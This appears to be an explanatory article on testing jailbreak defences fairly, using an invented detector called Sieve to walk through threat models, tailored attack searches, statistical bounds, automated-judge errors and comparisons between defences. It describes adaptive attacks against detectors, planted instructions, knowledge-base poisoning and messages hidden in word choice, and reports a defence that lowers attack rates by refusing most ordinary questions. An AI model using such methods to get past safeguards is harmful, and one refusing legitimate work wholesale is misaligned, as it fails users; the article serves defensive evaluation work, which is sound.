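| Acceptable ASR | EU code: developers set their own risk criteria | The maximum ASR |
| Retesting | UK principles and EU code: reassess safeguards over time | How often, and after which changes |

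## How would a fair test be run from start to finish?

Suppose a company wants to protect its chatbot from jailbreaks with a detector called Sieve. Sieve makes five randomly reworded copies of each prompt, scores every copy, and blocks the prompt if at least three scores exceed the threshold. Sieve and its results are invented, but a real test should follow the same order.

### Before the first attack

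The tester starts with the threat model. The attacker wants answers to forbidden requests and has a complete copy of Sieve and the chatbot to practise on. They know the threshold and the combination rule but can't predict the random rewordings, and they can make ten submissions to the live service for each forbidden request.

The tester then collects 300 forbidden requests on different subjects, and people check that each one really is forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from a published jailbreak study. One was clearly forbidden by the developer's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. Answers to allowed requests aren't failures, but they would be counted as failures in the ASR.

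Next, the tester freezes the defence by filing a dated record of the model version, the combination rule, the requests, the definition of success and the rule for ending the search. The thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) took this approach with a system that answers questions about UK building rules, registering ten hypotheses before the first attack. One was that false information would do more damage in the system's graph of linked facts than in its text. The text attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and the graph attack on 22. Without the record, readers couldn't have known that the prediction had failed.

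If the company repairs Sieve during the test, the repaired version needs its own test. The attacker can keep changing the attack, because they must be able to respond to the defence.

The company can accept an FPR of 1% and the delay from five passes. The tester takes 20,000 harmless prompts from the company's own traffic and sets the threshold so that the complete five-pass detector flags 200 of them. The tester also sets a threshold for every other combination of one, three or five passes with an FPR of 0.2%, 1% or 5%, which makes nine settings. The company must say now which setting it will use, because if it chose after seeing the results, it could pick one that did well only because the attacker was unlucky.

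The tester then runs the chosen setting on 10,000 fresh harmless prompts from the following week. Sieve flags 110 of them, an FPR of 1.1% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 1.3%). If it had flagged 300, the tester would have had to recalibrate and confirm the new threshold on another fresh sample.

### Running the attack

The tester uses five of the ten submissions on a fixed library of published attacks and the other five on attacks tailored to Sieve. The tester creates the tailored attacks using several kinds of search, all aimed at the combined verdict. The tester repeats the search for each setting and stops when doubling the number of steps doesn't raise any ASR by more than one percentage point.

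The tester runs the same attacks with the same budget on the chatbot without Sieve. The tester should also send this chatbot each plain request ten times, because repetition alone can be effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88%, although with a different judge. Luo and Han (2026) report in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that 80 plain repetitions succeeded on 98% of goals against Vicuna. With the same number of queries, the four attacks that used a language model to write prompts each succeeded on at most 91%.

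The table shows Sieve's ASR at each setting as the search gets longer.

| Passes | Target FPR | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps | 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | none | 90% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 41% | 62% | 70% | 71% |
| 1 | 1% | 27% | 44% | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 23% | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 31% | 49% | 58% | 58% |
| 3 | 1% | 16% | 27% | 34% | 34% |
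| 3 | 5% | 5% | 12% | 17% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 26% | 43% | 51% | 52% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% | 19% | 24% | **24% (headline)** |
| 5 | 5% | 2% | 7% | 11% | 11% |

The headline claim is based on the cell in bold. With five passes and a measured FPR of 1.1%, Sieve reduces the ASR from 96% to 24% against an attacker with 8,000 search steps and ten submissions per request.

An advertisement that quoted only the 2% in the bottom row would mislead readers, as would a critic who quoted only the 71% near the top. The 2% comes from an unfinished search, at a setting that flags five times as many harmless prompts as the company can accept. The 71% comes from a single-pass setting that the company doesn't plan to use.

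The tester publishes the whole grid, along with the code, thresholds, requests, random seeds, search settings and failed attacks. The record should include the verdict on every submission as well as the totals. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct an unfair comparison afterwards because the original researchers hadn't kept such detailed records. If working attacks are too dangerous to publish, the tester can give them to vetted researchers.

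### How many requests are enough?

Even if Sieve had stopped every attack on 100 requests, its true ASR against those attacks could be as high as about 3%. If attacks succeed on a share p of requests, the chance of no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so the test can't rule out lower rates at 95% confidence. For larger tests, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

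| Independent trials, no successes | Highest true ASR at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Small tests are common. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compared six conditions, from no defence to several defences combined, on two small models, using eight tasks for each of three kinds of attack. The combined defence had no failures, but for any one model and kind of attack, zero failures in eight tasks is compatible with a true ASR of up to 31%.

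The trials must also be independent. If a tester sends five requests 20 times each, and each request either always works or always fails, the 100 trials provide no more information than five. With no successes, the true ASR could then be as high as 45%.

Sieve's ASR avoids this problem by counting each request once, however many submissions the attacker makes. The attacker reached 72 of the 300 goals, or 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 29%. Halving the interval's width would take 1,200 requests.

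For a rate per submission, the tester can use a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole requests. The tester draws 300 requests at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and keeps all the submissions for each request together. The tester repeats this thousands of times, calculating the rate each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to compare reviews of 82 scientific papers, because reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

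The same arithmetic applies to Sieve's own votes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, calculates that six unanimous votes are needed to conclude with 95% confidence that most possible votes would agree, so even five matching verdicts from Sieve aren't quite enough.

None of these intervals covers attacks the tester didn't try. *Beyond AUROC* warns that its own intervals apply only to the jailbreak families in its data.

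### When the judge is wrong

Ten submissions for each of 300 requests can produce 3,000 responses. People can read that many for the headline cell, but an automated judge has to score the other cells in the grid.

In the headline cell, people found that the attacker had reached 72 goals. The judge correctly counted 65 of them and wrongly counted 11 of the other 228. Its labels would therefore have given 76 successes, or 25%, which is close to the human count because the 7 successes it missed offset most of the 11 it wrongly counted.

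They don't cancel when successes are rare. In the cell with an ASR of 2%, the judge had counted 20 successes out of 300, or 6.7%. The tester corrected this with a standard formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true ASR ≈ (reported ASR − judge's FPR) / (judge's TPR − judge's FPR).

Here the judge's TPR is 90.3% (65 of 72) and its FPR is 4.8% (11 of 228), which gives a corrected ASR of about 2.2%. The 95% interval runs from zero to about 7%, because the judge's error rates are estimates too.

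*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction formula becomes unstable when a judge is only slightly better than guessing. If the judge's TPR were 60% and its FPR 40%, a one-point change in the reported ASR would change the corrected ASR by five points.

A judge that misses most successful attacks can make a bad defence look perfect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. It concludes that, without human labels, a reported rate of zero places no limit on the true rate. Even if a judge were known from human labels to catch 20% of successful attacks, finding none in 100 requests would allow a true ASR of up to about 15%, compared with 3% for a perfect judge.

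The judge's error rates can also differ between attacks. Suffix attacks, for example, may make the model respond with nonsense that the judge mistakes for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting error rates separately for each system and each kind of attack. For the same reason, Sieve's tester should have people check samples from several cells of the grid.

Changing the judge can make one attack look stronger and another weaker. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, persuasive prompts succeeded 52.7% of the time according to a language model and 6.7% according to a trained classifier. For translated requests, the language model's figure was 2.7% and the classifier's was 62.7%. The paper recommends that testers use a different judge from the one that guided the attack. Otherwise, the search may have found prompts that exploit that judge's mistakes.

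The tester also has to define success before scoring. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated judges and counted partial successes as successes. It used a judge model without the usual restrictions, because an ordinary model might refuse to assess harmful text.

Alpay and Alpay avoid judges. Each of their attacks is designed to make the agent output a unique marker, and a program checks for an exact match. This removes the judge's errors, but an agent that leaks the same secret in different words counts as safe.

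### Counting success and detection together

A jailbreak works against Sieve only if the detector misses the prompt and the chatbot also complies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, the paper that introduced the detector MTK, calculate the joint rate from two separate measurements:

joint rate = ASR × (1 − TPR).

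Here, the ASR is how often the chatbot complies, whether or not the detector flags the prompt. On Llama-2, the tailored attack had an ASR of 72% and MTK had a TPR of 76%, so the paper reports a joint rate of 17%.

The formula is correct if the TPR covers only successful attacks, or if success and detection are independent. Zhang and colleagues describe a test set of 500 attack prompts, but they don't mention limiting the TPR to successful ones or show that success and detection are independent. The table shows three ways 100 attacks could produce the same ASR and TPR.

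| Outcome | Independent | Every missed attack succeeds | No missed attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, missed | 17 | 24 | 0 |
| Succeeds, flagged | 55 | 48 | 72 |
| Fails, missed | 7 | 0 | 24 |
| Fails, flagged | 21 | 28 | 4 |

The true joint rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 24%. At another of the paper's attack settings, the ASR was 38% and the TPR was 52%. The paper reports a joint rate of 18% there, but the true rate could be as high as 38%.

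The formula could be wrong in either direction. A heavily disguised prompt might escape the detector but also confuse the chatbot, which would make the true joint rate lower than the formula's estimate. But MTK reads the chatbot's internal state, so a prompt that looks harmless enough to get an answer might also be harder for MTK to detect, which would make the true rate higher. The tester can measure the true rate by recording both results for every attack and counting the attacks that succeed undetected.

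The attacker should also choose attack settings by the joint rate. Zhang and colleagues chose the attack whose objective most resembled MTK's score, then used the setting that gave it the highest ASR. Another of their attacks had a higher ASR (75%) and a higher calculated joint rate (19%). The difference is small, but an attacker could combine both attacks and use whichever worked on each request.

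Testing each part of a defence separately can be very misleading. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested a defence against secret messages hidden in a model's choice of synonyms. When the system rewrote every response, it stopped the receiver from fully recovering 103 of 104 messages. When it rewrote only the responses that its detector flagged, at a threshold set to limit false alarms, it stopped the receiver from fully recovering only one. With a more sensitive threshold, the system gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 harmless responses.

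A fair test should also count refusals separately, because a system that refuses most questions can have a low ASR without recognising the attacks. In He's thesis, six of seven defence configurations met the target for a low ASR. Those that checked answers against their sources met it by refusing 69% to 80% of questions under attack, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by up to 74 percentage points.

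### The same attacks or tailored ones?

There are two ways to make a test fair, and they conflict. Giving every defence the same attacks makes the scores comparable, while tailoring the attacks to each defence gives a more accurate estimate of the worst case.

*AgentSecBench* prioritises comparability by testing each defence on the same tasks with the same planted instructions. Alpay and Alpay argue that a comparison is meaningless if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. They exclude attacks that adapt over several messages and attacks in disguised text.

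Attacks succeeded in 18 of 48 runs with no defence, in 21 when markers labelled the untrusted text, and in 2 with a filter for suspicious phrases. The difference between 18 and 21 could easily be chance, but the filter clearly did better than the markers against these attacks. But the filter matches fixed patterns, so an attacker who knew them could probably rephrase the instruction to avoid them.

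In *CASCADE*, Luo and Han cover 19 attacks and 15 defences. They assume the same attacker knowledge throughout and give similar attacks the same number of queries. They selected five attacks, mostly for their performance against undefended models, and ran them only against the defences that had best preserved the quality of ordinary answers. The most protective combination of defences reduced the attack success rate by 97.4% on average, but nobody had tailored the attacks to it.

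Luo and Han acknowledge that this method could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. They argue that choosing attacks for specific defences could look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources. The first objection is much weaker if every defence gets its own tailored attack under the same rules. The second is harder to avoid, although a tester can reduce the resources needed by comparing fewer defences.

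The ranking of attacks can change with the query budget, so equal limits don't make a comparison neutral either. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a fictional story by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the story attack only one. When both were limited to five, the story attack won by 66% to 16%. A comparison should therefore report results at several budgets.

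A tester can report both kinds of result by running the same library of attacks against every defence, then running an attack tailored to each one, with the same search steps, submissions and working time for each defence. In this invented comparison, Sieve and two other defences are tested on the same 300 requests at an FPR of about 1%, with five submissions per request for each kind of attack.

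| Defence | ASR, same attacks | ASR, tailored attacks | ASR, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | 9% | 21% | 24% |
| Rival A | 4% | 57% | 58% |
| Rival B | 15% | 18% | 29% |

Rival A does best against the shared library, probably because it handles published attacks well, but it fails badly once the attacker studies it. Rival B does best against tailored attacks alone. Sieve has the lowest ASR when the attacker can use both kinds, as a real attacker would. If the company expects that kind of attacker, it should choose Sieve.

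The attacker reached 72 goals against Sieve and 87 against Rival B. If these came from separate samples, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. But both defences faced the same requests, so the tester can compare them request by request. If 18 goals were reachable only against Rival B and 3 only against Sieve, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than one time in 500. *Breaking the Assumptions* uses tests that ignore this pairing, which can hide a real difference between defences.

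Equal working time doesn't guarantee equally good tailored attacks, because the tester may understand one defence better than another. To address this, the designers of each defence could attack the others, since they have a strong motive to find a rival's weaknesses. The tester would then score each defence by the combined successes of everyone who attacked it.
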